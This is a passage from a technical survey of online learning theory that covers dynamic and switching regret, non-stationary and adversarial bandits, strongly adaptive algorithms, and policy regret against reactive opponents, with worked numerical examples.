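| 10 | 11,000 | 4,583 | 8,402 | 1,581 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 14,177 | 22,732 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 44,733 | 68,761 | 15,811 |

Ader's regret bound is larger than Zinkevich's when the comparator barely moves. At a path length of 1,000, Zinkevich's bound guarantees nothing, because regret can't exceed a million here, while Ader's bound is about 0.07 per round. At a path length of 100, combining the copies contributes only 1,334 to Ader's bound of 22,732.

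The basic version of Ader computes a gradient for every copy in every round. An improved version replaces each loss with its tangent at the point the learner played. The tangent has the same slope everywhere, so one gradient per round is enough for all the copies, and regret on the tangents is never smaller than regret on the real losses. Ader can also use a model of how the best decision moves, and then P counts only the comparator's departures from the model.

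These bounds don't include switching costs. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) gives an algorithm for the case where every change of decision, however small, adds a fixed cost. Its regret bound is of order T^(2/3)P^(1/3) up to logarithmic factors, or √T if that is larger.

### Faster rates for curved losses

Curved losses allow a regret rate of T^(1/3)P^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. At T = 1,000,000 and P = 100, this is about 2,150, compared with 10,000 for √(TP). Dheeraj Baby and Yu-Xiang Wang first proved the faster rate in 2021, with a long analysis of the best possible comparator sequence. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter proof.

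For strongly convex losses, some algorithms have regret of only about S + 1, up to logarithmic factors, against a comparator that switches S times. One way to extend this bound to a moving comparator is to approximate it with a sequence that stays still until the comparator is a distance ε away, then jumps to it. This sequence switches at most P/ε times, but it can be off by ε in every round, which adds at most GεT to the loss. With the best ε, the total is of order √(TP), no better than for losses without curvature.

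Wang, Yang and colleagues instead use a random sequence that equals the comparator on average. In one dimension, random rounding produces such a sequence. For example, rounding 0.37 to a multiple of 0.1 gives 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.37. If a single random draw sets the rounding threshold for the whole game, the rounded sequence switches P/ε times on average, where ε is the grid spacing. Because the rounding errors average to zero, the slope of the loss adds nothing to the expected loss, and the curvature adds only about ε² per round.

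The total is about P/ε + Tε². It is smallest when ε = (P/T)^(1/3), which makes it of order T^(1/3)P^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000 and P = 1, ε is 0.01, and the 100 switches and the rounding errors each add about 100 to the total. The random sequence is used only in the proof, and the learner never draws it.

Exp-concave losses may be curved in only some directions, so the number of coordinates d also matters. The factor in front of T^(1/3)P^(2/3) fell from d^(23/6) in Baby and Wang's first paper to d in 2025 and d^(2/3) in September 2026. At d = 64, these factors are about 8.4 million, 64 and 16. In October, Li, Wu and colleagues lowered it to d^(1/3), or 4, and proved this optimal in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026). Their laboratory's automated research system, Colombo, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, did nearly all the research.

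In the lower bound, each loss depends on a single coordinate, so a learner that sees the whole loss function still learns about only one coordinate per round. Once the path length P exceeds about T/d², curvature no longer improves the regret rate, which returns to √(TP). With ten coordinates and a million rounds, this happens at a path length of about 10,000.

The fast rate also requires bounded gradients, which the investor's logarithmic loss generally lacks.

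### From guarantees on blocks to a moving comparator

A learner with low regret on every block adapts to change, so it may also do well against a moving comparator. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) quotes Hazan's textbook as calling the block measure "more general than dynamic regret". That claim is based on a reduction in *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which bounds regret against each round's minimiser.

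Take a block of τ rounds in which the losses vary by V_b in total, and consider the minimiser of the block's first loss. In any later round of the block, its loss is at most 2V_b above that round's minimum, because the loss at any point has changed by at most V_b. The best fixed point on the block therefore loses at most 2τV_b more than the minimisers. A strongly adaptive learner loses about √τ more than that fixed point, so its total regret over T/τ blocks is about

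T/√τ + 2τV.

As blocks get longer, the first term shrinks and the second grows, and the best length gives regret of order T^(2/3)V^(1/3). For a million rounds and V = 10, blocks of about 855 rounds give regret of roughly 51,000, ignoring logarithms and the constants in the adaptive bound. Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi proved in 2015 that this rate is optimal for convex losses. Their algorithm restarts gradient descent on a schedule that depends on V, while a strongly adaptive learner doesn't need to know V. For strongly convex losses, the same argument gives the optimal rate √(TV), up to logarithmic factors.

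The same argument gives a weaker bound for arbitrary comparators. According to Zhang, Lu and Yang (2020), in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously*, the bound is T^(2/3)P^(1/3). For a million rounds and P = 1, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √(TP). They left open whether a better proof could close the gap. For the experts problem, Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire had shown in 2015 that block guarantees imply the optimal rate.

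### The block-length dilemma

Wang, Zhao and Zhou prove that no better proof exists for convex losses in general. In their counterexample, the decision set is a disc of radius 1, and the comparator alternates between two points near the top of the circle, a distance δ to the left and right of the centre line, staying at each for a long stretch. Each round's loss is linear, zero at the comparator's current point and positive elsewhere on the disc.

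With δ = 0.063 and a path length of at most 1, the comparator can move seven times, which divides a million rounds into eight stretches of 125,000. The best fixed point is the top of the circle, which loses about δ²/2, or 0.002, in every round. Suppose the learner's regret on every block of L rounds is at most √L. This guarantee yields a bound on dynamic regret in two main ways:

- Applying it to each stretch separately gives 8 × 354, or about 2,830.
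- Applying it once to the whole game gives 1,000, plus the 1,990 that the top of the circle loses to the moving comparator, or about 2,990.

A smaller δ lets the comparator move more often, so the separate stretches add more regret, while with a larger δ no fixed point approximates the comparator well over a long block. The bounds for these two effects grow as √(T/δ) and Tδ², respectively. They balance at δ = T^(−1/5), where both are of order T^(3/5). The optimal rate for a path length of 1 is √T. At T = 1,000,000, T^(3/5) is 3,981 and √T is 1,000.

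These rates leave out constants, which hide the gap at this horizon because gradient descent tuned to the path length has a regret bound of about 2,740 on this problem. The gap is visible over 10^12 rounds with δ = 0.004, where the block guarantees give a bound of about 9 million and gradient descent gives about 2.8 million.

Averaging over overlapping blocks doesn't help either. Wang, Zhao and Zhou use linear programming duality to show that some sequence of decisions meets every block guarantee and still has regret equal to the best bound any combination of blocks can prove. The counterexample limits what the guarantee implies, but it doesn't show that SAOL or CBCE would ever make those decisions.

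Curvature doesn't remove the problem. On another rounded set, with quadratic losses and a path length of 1, block guarantees allow regret of order T^(2/5), while the optimal rate is T^(1/3). At T = 1,000,000, T^(2/5) is about 251 and T^(1/3) is 100.

### Why the shape of the decision set matters

On a disc, each point on the edge is the best decision for a different linear loss, so a small change in the loss moves the best decision slightly. A moving comparator can follow these changes with a short path, but no single point is best for two of the losses.

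If the decision set is a square with corners at (±1, ±1), the same two losses have their minima at the top left and top right corners, which are a distance of 2 apart. A comparator with a path length of 1 can't move from one to the other. If two minimisers on a square are close enough, they lie on the same side or on sides that meet at a corner, and some corner is best for both losses. A comparator fixed at that corner can then replace the moving one at no extra loss.

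For linear losses on a fixed decision set, Wang, Zhao and Zhou prove that block guarantees imply the optimal rate for long games exactly when the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. GPT-6 helped them derive this condition. The condition explains the earlier result for experts, since the probability distributions over N experts form a polytope. However, the constants depend on the polytope, and the bound can be useless for a polygon with a million sides, which is almost a disc.

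### Restoring the rate with a larger decision set

Zhang, Lu and Yang give an algorithm with near-optimal regret both on every block and against moving comparators. It runs copies of gradient descent on blocks much like SAOL's, but each new copy starts where the previous copy on a block of the same length stopped. All the copies for one block length then act as a single gradient descent that runs through the whole game with one step size, as in Ader.

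Wang, Zhao and Zhou have a more general solution, a wrapper around any strongly adaptive algorithm. The inner algorithm works on a ball with twice the radius of one that contains the real decision set. For convex losses, each round goes as follows:

1. The inner algorithm proposes a point y in the larger ball.
2. The learner plays x, the nearest point in the real set, and computes the gradient of the loss there.
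3. If y is outside the set and the gradient favours moving further out, the learner removes the part of the gradient that points in the direction from x to y.
4. It gives the inner algorithm the linear loss with this corrected gradient.

The correction ensures that the learner's real regret is never larger than the inner algorithm's regret on the linear losses. The inner algorithm's guarantee now also covers comparators outside the real set, which was missing in the disc example. If the losses in that example are extended linearly beyond the edge, the point (0, 1.002), just above the top of the disc, has zero loss in every round, so this one fixed point matches the moving comparator for the whole game.

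The general proof uses a similar shift. It divides the game into about 1 + P blocks, in each of which the comparator travels at most a fixed distance. Replacing the comparator with its last position in the block adds an error of at most M times the distance it travels there, where M is the greatest length of the running sum of gradients in the block. The proof cuts the block where the sum reaches this length and, for the first part, shifts the fixed comparator in the direction opposite to the sum. The shift exactly offsets the largest error the replacement could add. This leaves about 2(1 + P) blocks with no approximation error, so the learner's total regret is of order √(T(1 + P)), up to logarithmic factors.

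With different surrogate losses, the wrapper also gives the T^(1/3)P^(2/3) rate for curved losses. The larger ball makes the constants worse.

Path length can also overstate how hard a comparator is to follow, because it doesn't distinguish a steady drift from an unpredictable walk of the same length. Suppose the best decision moves from −1 to 1 at a constant speed over a million rounds, with squared losses. Its path length is 2, and T^(1/3)P^(2/3) is about 159. If the inner algorithm can compete with straight lines instead of fixed points on every block, the same wrapper's regret grows only as a power of log T.

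## Bandits whose best arm changes

With full feedback, a learner sees an improvement in any action, or *arm*, as soon as it happens. With bandit feedback, an arm that the learner has stopped playing can become the best one without affecting anything the learner observes. The learner can detect this only by continuing to play arms that look worse, which adds loss if nothing has changed.

Suppose the commuter has no traffic app and takes a highway with a constant delay of 0.3. Roadworks give the back road a delay of 0.8. When they end, at some unknown time, its delay will drop to 0. If the commuter tries the back road on every Hth trip, each try during the roadworks adds 0.5 to the total loss. After the roadworks end, the commuter may take another H trips to notice and loses 0.3 on each of them. Over 10,000 trips the total loss is at most about 5,000/H + 0.3H, which is smallest at H = 129,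 where it is 77. With the app, the commuter would lose 0.3 once.

Xiaojin Zhang's *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) works out the tradeoff between regret when nothing changes and regret when one arm improves once. Rewards have no randomness, so the regret comes entirely from the need to check whether an arm has improved. With two arms, a known difference of 0.5 between them and a million rounds, a learner that keeps its regret below 100 when nothing changes must accept a regret of about 3,000 when an arm improves, up to constant factors. Keeping regret below 10 when nothing changes raises the regret after an improvement to about 24,000.

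### Restarting Exp3 under a variation budget

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) studies arms with random rewards between 0 and 1 whose means may change in every round. The largest change in any arm's mean in each round, summed over the game, may not exceed a *variation budget* V. This allows a slow drift, a few jumps or a burst of changes early on. The comparator plays the arm with the highest mean in every round. Its choice depends on the means and not on the random draws, so it doesn't benefit from noise.

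Their algorithm, Rexp3, divides the game into blocks of L rounds and restarts Exp3 at the beginning of each block. The proof adds up two kinds of regret:

1. Within a block, Exp3's regret against the best single arm is at most √(2KL ln K).
2. Let V_b be the variation inside the block. As with convex losses, comparing the learner with the best arm of each round instead of the block's best single arm adds at most 2V_b to the regret per round, or 2V_bL over the block.
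3. Over all T/L blocks, the regret is at most T√(2K ln K / L) + 2LV.

Short blocks waste rounds on relearning which arm is good, and long blocks rely on outdated information. The table shows the bound for ten arms, a million rounds and V = 1.

| Block length | Regret from relearning | Regret from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 214,600 | 2,000 | 216,600 |
| 10,000 | 67,900 | 20,000 | 87,900 |
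| 100,000 | 21,500 | 200,000 | 221,500 |

Ignoring constants and the number of arms, the two terms are T/√L and LV. They are equal when L = (T/V)^(2/3), which is 10,000 here. Each term is then V^(1/3)T^(2/3), also 10,000. With the number of arms K included, the rate is (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to a factor of (ln K)^(1/3). The powers of V and T are the same as for convex losses with full feedback. If the means never change, regret grows only as √T, so even a small fixed budget raises the exponent of T from 1/2 to 2/3.

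Besbes and colleagues simulated two arms whose means followed sine waves in opposite phase, for up to 40,000 rounds and with 20,000 runs per setting. With V = 3, regret grew as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When V grew as a power of T, the measured exponents were 0.04 to 0.09 above the predicted ones (0.92 instead of 0.83 for V proportional to √T). The simulations therefore support the general pattern better than the exact exponents, although the theory is about much longer games.

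### Why the rate cannot be beaten

For the lower bound, the environment also divides the game into blocks of L rounds. At the start of each block it picks one arm at random and gives it a mean reward of 1/2 + ε, while the others have a mean of 1/2. If ε is about √(K/L), the learner can't reliably identify the good arm before the block ends, as in the lower bound for Exp3. Earlier blocks don't help, because each draw is independent. The learner therefore loses a constant fraction of ε per round for the whole game.

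Each new block uses ε of the variation budget, so the blocks can't be too short. The shortest length the budget allows is K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3). With ten arms, a million rounds and V = 1, there are about 46 blocks of 21,500 rounds, ε is about 0.02, and the regret is of order 21,500.

If V grows in proportion to T, this lower bound does too, and no algorithm can have sublinear regret. For example, if the largest change in any arm's mean averages 0.001 per round, regret with ten arms stays of order 0.2 per round, however long the game lasts. In 2008, Slivkins and Upfal had already found linear regret for means that follow Brownian motion, a continuous random walk.

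Much of the difficulty comes from noise. Xiaojin Zhang shows that without noise, the regret rate for V ≥ 1 is only √(KVT), as long as there are many more rounds than arms. The remaining regret comes from the need to check the arms. The algorithm plays every arm once at the start of each block and then stays with the best one. For ten arms, a million rounds and V = 1, its regret bound with blocks of 2,236 rounds is about 9,000, a tenth of the bound for Rexp3.

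### Learning without knowing the budget

Rexp3 needs to know V to choose its block length. If it uses blocks of 10,000 rounds but V is 50, the drift term alone is a million, and the guarantee is useless. Yining Wang points out in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) that V is typically unknown in practice.

One solution is to learn how much past data to use. The algorithm in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) uses only the most recent w rounds. At the start of each block of rounds, a separate Exp3 algorithm picks w from a list, and it receives the block's total reward as feedback. This *bandit-over-bandit* method doesn't need to know V, but its regret is of order V^(1/4)T^(3/4) instead of V^(1/3)T^(2/3). For a million rounds and V = 1, these expressions equal about 31,600 and 10,000.

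Later methods look for changes directly. AdSwitch, from *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019), finds the best arm and then plays it, checking the others periodically. It was the first algorithm to reach a nearly optimal regret bound without using the number of changes to set its parameters. *Optimal Dynamic Regret for Bandits without Prior Information* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents this result together with a similar one for contextual bandits, where the learner receives information before each choice.

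Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo turned the idea into a general method, MASTER, in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021). It takes an existing bandit algorithm that maintains an optimistic estimate of the best available reward, and runs copies of it for different lengths of time. In a stretch of 1,024 rounds, for example, MASTER starts a fresh copy with probability 1/8 in each of the 64 slots of 16 rounds, and with probability 1/2 in each of the four slots of 256 rounds. When several copies overlap, the shortest one chooses the arm. Short copies can detect large improvements quickly, but detecting small improvements takes longer copies.

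MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests fails:

- A copy that has just finished earned clearly more on average than the lowest optimistic estimate so far, which means that some arm has improved.
- The rewards since the last restart are clearly lower on average than the optimistic estimates, which means that the arms in use have become worse.

The regret is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even when V is unknown. Wang extended this result to continuous decisions with smooth, strongly curved rewards. These methods all rely on averages because they assume that each reward is a random draw around some mean. That assumption need not hold when an adversary sets every loss separately.

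### Switching regret with adversarial losses

For adversarial losses, the usual comparator is the best sequence of arms that switches at most S times. The 2002 paper that introduced Exp3 also contains a variant for this problem, EXP3.S. After each update, EXP3.S mixes in a little of the uniform distribution, as Fixed-Share does with full feedback. Its regret with learning rate η is of order

(S + 1)(log T)/η + ηKT.

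The first term is the regret from adjusting to each switch, and the second is the regret from reacting to noisy estimates. If S is known in advance, the learner can balance the two and achieve regret of √((S + 1)KT) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. With ten arms and a million rounds, this rate is about 3,200 for a fixed comparator and 31,600 for one with 99 switches.

A learner that doesn't know S has to guess η. The table shows the sum of the two terms for two choices of η, again with ten arms and a million rounds, but leaves out the logarithm.

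| | Comparator never switches | Comparator switches 99 times |
|---|---|---|
| η set for no switches (0.00032) | 6,300 | 319,000 |
| η set for 99 switches (0.0032) | 31,900 | 63,200 |

With full feedback, a strongly adaptive algorithm such as SAOL solves this problem for every S at once.

### Why an adaptive adversary rules out one algorithm for every S

Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that no bandit algorithm can achieve regret of order √(SKT) for every number of switches S at once against an adaptive adversary. Suppose an algorithm's regret is C√(KT) against comparators with at most one switch. Then for every S larger than about C², an adaptive adversary can force regret of order (S/C)√(KT) against comparators with S switches, or of order T if that is smaller. If C is constant, regret therefore grows in proportion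 to S instead of √S. For S = 100, ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 316,000 instead of 31,600, ignoring constant factors. Reducing the larger figure requires a higher C, which means a weaker guarantee against comparators with at most one switch. Marinov and Zimmert also give an algorithm that achieves every such tradeoff, up to logarithmic factors.

*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) gives a simpler version of the proof with two arms and no noise. Arm 1 always has loss 1/2. Arm 2 normally has loss 1, but the adversary sometimes lowers it to 0 for a stretch of M rounds. If the learner plays arm 2 during such a stretch, the adversary immediately raises its loss back to 1.

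The game consists of S/2 equal periods. If the learner is likely to check arm 2 often in a period, the adversary keeps that arm's loss at 1, and each check adds 1/2 to the regret. If the learner is likely to check it rarely, the adversary puts the good stretch where a check is least likely. The learner then misses the whole stretch with probability at least 1/2, and missing it adds M/2 to the regret.

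As a result, an algorithm with static regret of order √T must have regret of order S√T against the best arm of each round. With a million rounds and S = 100, this is 100,000, while an algorithm designed for 100 changes would have about √(ST) = 10,000. Marinov and Zimmert's own construction uses random losses and at least three arms, and it works even if the learner is told when each switch happens.

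An oblivious adversary can't end a good stretch when the learner finds it. The learner can then play arm 2 until the stretch ends and gain 1/2 per round relative to arm 1, which offsets the losses from its earlier checks. Qian and Wei illustrate this with periods of √T rounds, each containing one good stretch. A million rounds contain 1,000 periods of 1,000 rounds. Suppose the learner checks arm 2 with probability 0.032 per round and stays with it when it is good. If the stretch lasts n rounds, the regret against arm 1 in that period is at most about 32 − n/2, which is negative once n exceeds 63. A learner that never checks has no regret against arm 1 and loses n/2 relative to the best arm of each round, which is small when n is small.

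The learner doesn't know n in advance, but it can decide how often to check by using *Blackwell approachability*, a method for keeping several running totals low at once. Qian and Wei's general algorithm achieves optimal static and dynamic regret together, but only if the losses have no noise and change a known number of times.

### One algorithm for every number of switches

*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Mengxiao Zhang, September 2026) removed both restrictions. Against any losses fixed in advance, its single algorithm has expected regret of order √((S + 1)KT) · log⁴ T for every S, without knowing S. The best earlier method, a version of bandit-over-bandit, had an additional regret term of K^(1/4)T^(3/4), even if the comparator never switches. For ten arms and a million rounds, that term is about 56,000.

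The algorithm starts with a *main learner*, a copy of EXP3.S with a low learning rate η, and looks for evidence that this rate is too low. If the main learner does badly against a comparator that switches, a single arm must clearly beat it on some stretches of rounds. The algorithm searches for such stretches with many small tests, without trying to estimate S or locate the switches.

The tests run on *test intervals* that are fixed in advance and have power-of-two lengths, much like SAOL's blocks. A million rounds allow 20 different lengths, so at most 20 tests are active at any time. Any stretch on which the comparator stays with one arm splits into about log T of these intervals.

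Each round goes as follows, with q denoting the main learner's probabilities:

1. The learner tosses a fair coin.
2. If it comes up heads, the learner draws an arm from q and updates the main learner as in EXP3.S.
3. If it comes up tails, the learner leaves q unchanged. It shifts a little probability towards the arms that the active tests favour, draws an arm from the resulting distribution p, and uses the loss ℓ to update the tests.
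4. After tails, it also adds ℓ · (q/p − 1) to a running total called the *credit*, where q and p are the two probabilities of the arm it played. On average, this amount is the difference between the expected losses of q and p.
5. When the credit reaches 4KTη, it doubles η, restarts the main learner from equal probabilities, discards the active tests and resets the credit to zero.

About 2T tests start over the whole game, and most find nothing, so each must add very little regret. Every test therefore starts with T/(T + 1) of its weight on following the main learner and spreads the remaining 1/(T + 1) over the K arms.

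Each test also needs a learning rate, but the rate required to detect an improvement depends on the improvement's size, which is unknown in advance. Zhang draws each rate at random by dividing a fixed small multiple of η by a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Most rates are low, but about one in a hundred is at least 100 times the minimum. A test can detect a large improvement at almost any rate, but a small one only at a high rate. Missing a small improvement adds little regret.

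A higher learning rate η raises the noise term ηKT, but the credit collected before each doubling is also large enough to offset this increase. The learner's real regret equals the main learner's regret minus the credit, because the tests have already lowered the loss by that amount.

For any given S, the proof handles low and high learning rates separately. While η is too low for S, the tests limit how far the main learner can fall behind, and this bound doesn't contain the term (S + 1)(log T)/η. Once η is high enough, the usual EXP3.S bound applies, and that term halves each time η doubles again. Going from the right rate for no switches to the right rate for 99 switches takes three or four doublings.

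The result is about very long games. With ten arms and a million rounds, the learning rate would never change, because the first doubling needs a credit of about 1.4 million and the credit can grow by at most 1 per round. Even with the unspecified constant set to 1, the regret bound for a fixed comparator exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T is more than five trillion.

### Why no bandit algorithm is strongly adaptive

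Daniely and colleagues proved that for any ε > 0, no bandit algorithm can keep its regret on every block of τ rounds to order τ^(1−ε), even with extra factors of log T. Regret on a block can't exceed τ, so this rules out any useful guarantee of this kind. The proof needs only two arms and an oblivious adversary:

1. Suppose that arm 1 always loses 0.5, arm 2 always loses 1, and the algorithm's total regret is at most k. Each play of arm 2 adds 0.5, so the algorithm plays arm 2 at most 2k times on average.
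2. Divide the game into 4k blocks of T/(4k) rounds. In at least one of them, the algorithm plays arm 2 at most half a time on average, so with probability at least 1/2 it never plays arm 2 there.
3. Now change the losses so that arm 2 loses 0 throughout that block. An algorithm that doesn't play arm 2 in the block can't notice the difference and loses 0.5 in each of its rounds.
4. The expected regret on the block is therefore at least a quarter of its length.

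For a million rounds and k = 1,000, the block has 250 rounds and the regret on it is at least 62, while √250 is about 16. In general, a strongly adaptive algorithm must have low regret on the whole game, since the whole game is also a block. Low regret on the whole game requires a small k, which makes the unchecked block long. Regret proportional to the length of a long block violates the guarantee.

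This is consistent with Zhang's theorem, which also assumes an oblivious adversary and covers every S, because switching regret is a total over the whole game. The learner may do badly on one short block as long as the total stays low. A comparator that switches to arm 2 for the 250 rounds and then back has S = 2. Missing the block entirely adds 125 to the learner's regret, while √((S + 1)KT) is about 2,400.

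An adversary could include many such blocks, but the comparator would then need more switches, which raises the allowed regret. If the blocks are frequent enough to push regret above even this higher limit, then in a long enough game the tests detect enough of them to build up credit, and the learner explores more. Neither mechanism protects the learner on a particular block chosen in advance by an adversary that knows its algorithm.

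### What one extra observation per round changes

The impossibility proof assumes that the learner can check an arm only by playing it and suffering its loss. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner observe the loss of one additional arm per round without suffering it. Their example is tuning a large machine learning model, where each arm is a set of training settings. Every observation requires training the model, so observing all the arms would be too expensive.

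Their algorithm, StABL, runs copies of Exp3 on blocks like SAOL's, combines their recommendations in a similar way, and updates all the copies using only the additional observation. It draws the additional arm half the time from the average of the copies' distributions, and half the time from a distribution that favours any arm to which at least one copy gives a high probability. Choosing the additional arm uniformly at random would also work, but the regret would be larger by a factor of √K.

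The regret on every block of τ rounds is of order √(Kτ log K) · (log T)^1.5. This dependence on K and τ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, so one free observation per round is enough to restore strong adaptivity. The logarithms still matter in practice, because with ten arms, a million rounds and the constant set to 1, the bound is smaller than the block length only for blocks of more than about 61,000 rounds.

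## When the environment reacts to the learner

Static, switching and dynamic regret all give a misleading score to a learner facing an adaptive adversary, such as the shop whose rival matched its price cut. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the benchmark as the loss in a peculiar situation where the adversary reacts to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly plays something else. They point out that a learner can achieve low regret by raising the comparators' losses. If playing some action always gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner that keeps playing it has almost no regret, because every comparator does equally badly.

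### A game in which low regret pays badly

The same problem arises with a milder opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 0.6 if they both cooperate and 0.2 if they both defect. If only one defects, suppose the defector earns 1 and the cooperator 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous action. The table shows two simple learners over 1,000 rounds.

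| | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's payoff | 200.8 | 600 |
| Best fixed action against the opponent's actual moves | 200.8 | 1,000 |
| Static regret | 0 | 400 |
| Best fixed action if the opponent had reacted to it | 600 | 600 |
| Regret against that benchmark | 399.2 | 0 |

Static regret ranks the two learners in the wrong order. In any round, defecting earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating, so a learner's static regret is at least 0.2 times the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 18.6 here, so it cooperates in at most 93 rounds on average. Each round of cooperation adds at most 0.6 to what constant defection would earn, so Hedge earns at most about 257 in total, less than half of what it would earn by cooperating throughout.

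*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that when both players in this game minimise static regret, their average play converges to mutual defection and they earn 0.2 a round. Two tit-for-tat players would earn 0.6.

### Policy regret

*Policy regret* compares the learner with what the comparator would really have lost. Let f_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the loss in round t after the learner has played a₁ to a_t. The policy regret is then

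[f₁(a₁) + f₂(a₁, a₂) + … + f_T(a₁, …, a_T)] − min over a of [f₁(a) + f₂(a, a) + … + f_T(a, …, a)]

With an oblivious adversary, each loss depends only on the current action, so policy regret equals static regret. The last row of the table shows the policy regret.

Low policy regret can require high static regret. To earn close to 600 against tit-for-tat, a learner has to cooperate in at least about two thirds of the rounds, which makes its static regret at least about 130. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved that, for some adversaries that remember only a few rounds, every sequence of actions with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other.

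They also found that low static regret implies low policy regret when the opponent is itself running a stable learning algorithm such as Hedge or Exp3. These algorithms change their probabilities slowly, so the learner's last few actions hardly affect the opponent's next move. But this version of policy regret counts only the opponent's reactions to the learner's last m actions, with m much smaller than √T. It leaves out how a slowly learning opponent would have behaved after a thousand rounds of different play, which can matter a lot when a rival is learning to respond to prices.

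Liu and colleagues let the comparator react to the history, so the learner competes with strategies such as tit-for-tat as well as fixed actions. They show that sublinear regret then requires limits on the memory of both the comparator and the opponents, and on how much the comparator changes over time.

### Why unlimited memory makes learning impossible

Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the learner is at least as likely to start with A as with B. Both actions have a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round, both have a loss of 1 if the learner started with A, and 0 if it started with B. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2, while always playing B would have lost nothing. Its static regret is zero because both actions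 have the same loss in every round. Full feedback doesn't help, since the learner chooses its first action before it has seen any losses.

Real environments rarely react this severely, so most later work limits how the adversary can react. An adversary is *m-memory-bounded* if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. Tit-for-tat, for example, has m = 1. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but limits the total size of the adversary's reactions to order √T.

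### Playing in blocks

Against a memory-bounded adversary, a learner can find out what a fixed action would really lose by playing it for long enough. Arora and colleagues turn this into a general method that works with any bandit algorithm whose static regret after J rounds is at most R(J):

1. Divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, ask the bandit algorithm for an action and play it for the whole block.
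3. At the end, give the algorithm the average loss over the block, as if the block had been a single round.

In the first m rounds of a block, the losses may still depend on the previous block's action. This adds at most m to the regret per block, or Tm/τ in total. In the remaining rounds the adversary remembers only the current action, so the losses are the ones that playing it forever would have produced. The bandit algorithm plays T/τ rounds, each worth τ real ones. With a further τ for an incomplete last block, the policy regret is at most

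τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For Exp3 with ten arms, a million rounds and m = 1, the best block length is about 44, which gives a bound of about 67,800, ten times Exp3's usual 6,800. The bound's growth rate rises from T^(1/2) to T^(2/3) for Exp3, and from T^(3/4) to T^(4/5) for the bandit convex method of Flaxman and colleagues. The learner can set the block length τ without knowing m, but the guarantee applies only if τ exceeds m.

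The same idea works when the adversary responds to policies instead of single actions. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the adversary's behaviour depends on the learner's last m policies, so it stops changing once the learner has kept one policy for m episodes.

### Switching costs with full feedback

The simplest reaction to the past is a *switching cost*. The adversary fixes its losses in advance, but the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes its action, as an investor pays commission or a factory stops to retool. The environment therefore has a memory of one round. The comparator never switches, so it incurs no switching cost.

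With full feedback, switching costs don't change the √T rate. One method is the Shrinking Dartboard algorithm of Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler, which gives each action the same probability as Hedge in every round but rarely changes its mind. After a loss ℓ, Hedge multiplies the weight of the current action by e^(−ηℓ). The algorithm keeps the action with exactly this probability and otherwise draws a new one from Hedge's updated distribution. It redraws at most ηT times on average, so the total regret is at most

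(ln K)/η + ηT/8 + ηT.

With ten actions and a million rounds, the best η makes this about 3,200, compared with 1,070 for Hedge when switching is free.

### Why bandits have to buy information with switches

With bandit feedback, the block method gives regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that the exponent 2/3 is unavoidable, though its proof uses losses that can drift outside a fixed range.

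There are two actions. The loss of the first follows a random walk, changing every round by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The loss of the second is either always higher by ε or always lower by ε, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that stays with one action sees only the steps of the random walk, which are the same for both actions. It learns about the gap only when it switches, and then the change in loss also includes a random step, which obscures the gap.

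With a million rounds and ε = T^(−1/3) = 0.01, the learner needs about 1/ε² = 10,000 switches to tell which action is better, which adds 10,000 in switching costs. If it switches much less often, it picks the worse action about half the time and loses about 0.01 × 1,000,000 / 2 = 5,000. The regret is of order T^(2/3) either way. Without switching costs, the learner could alternate for 10,000 rounds, lose about 50, and then play the better action.

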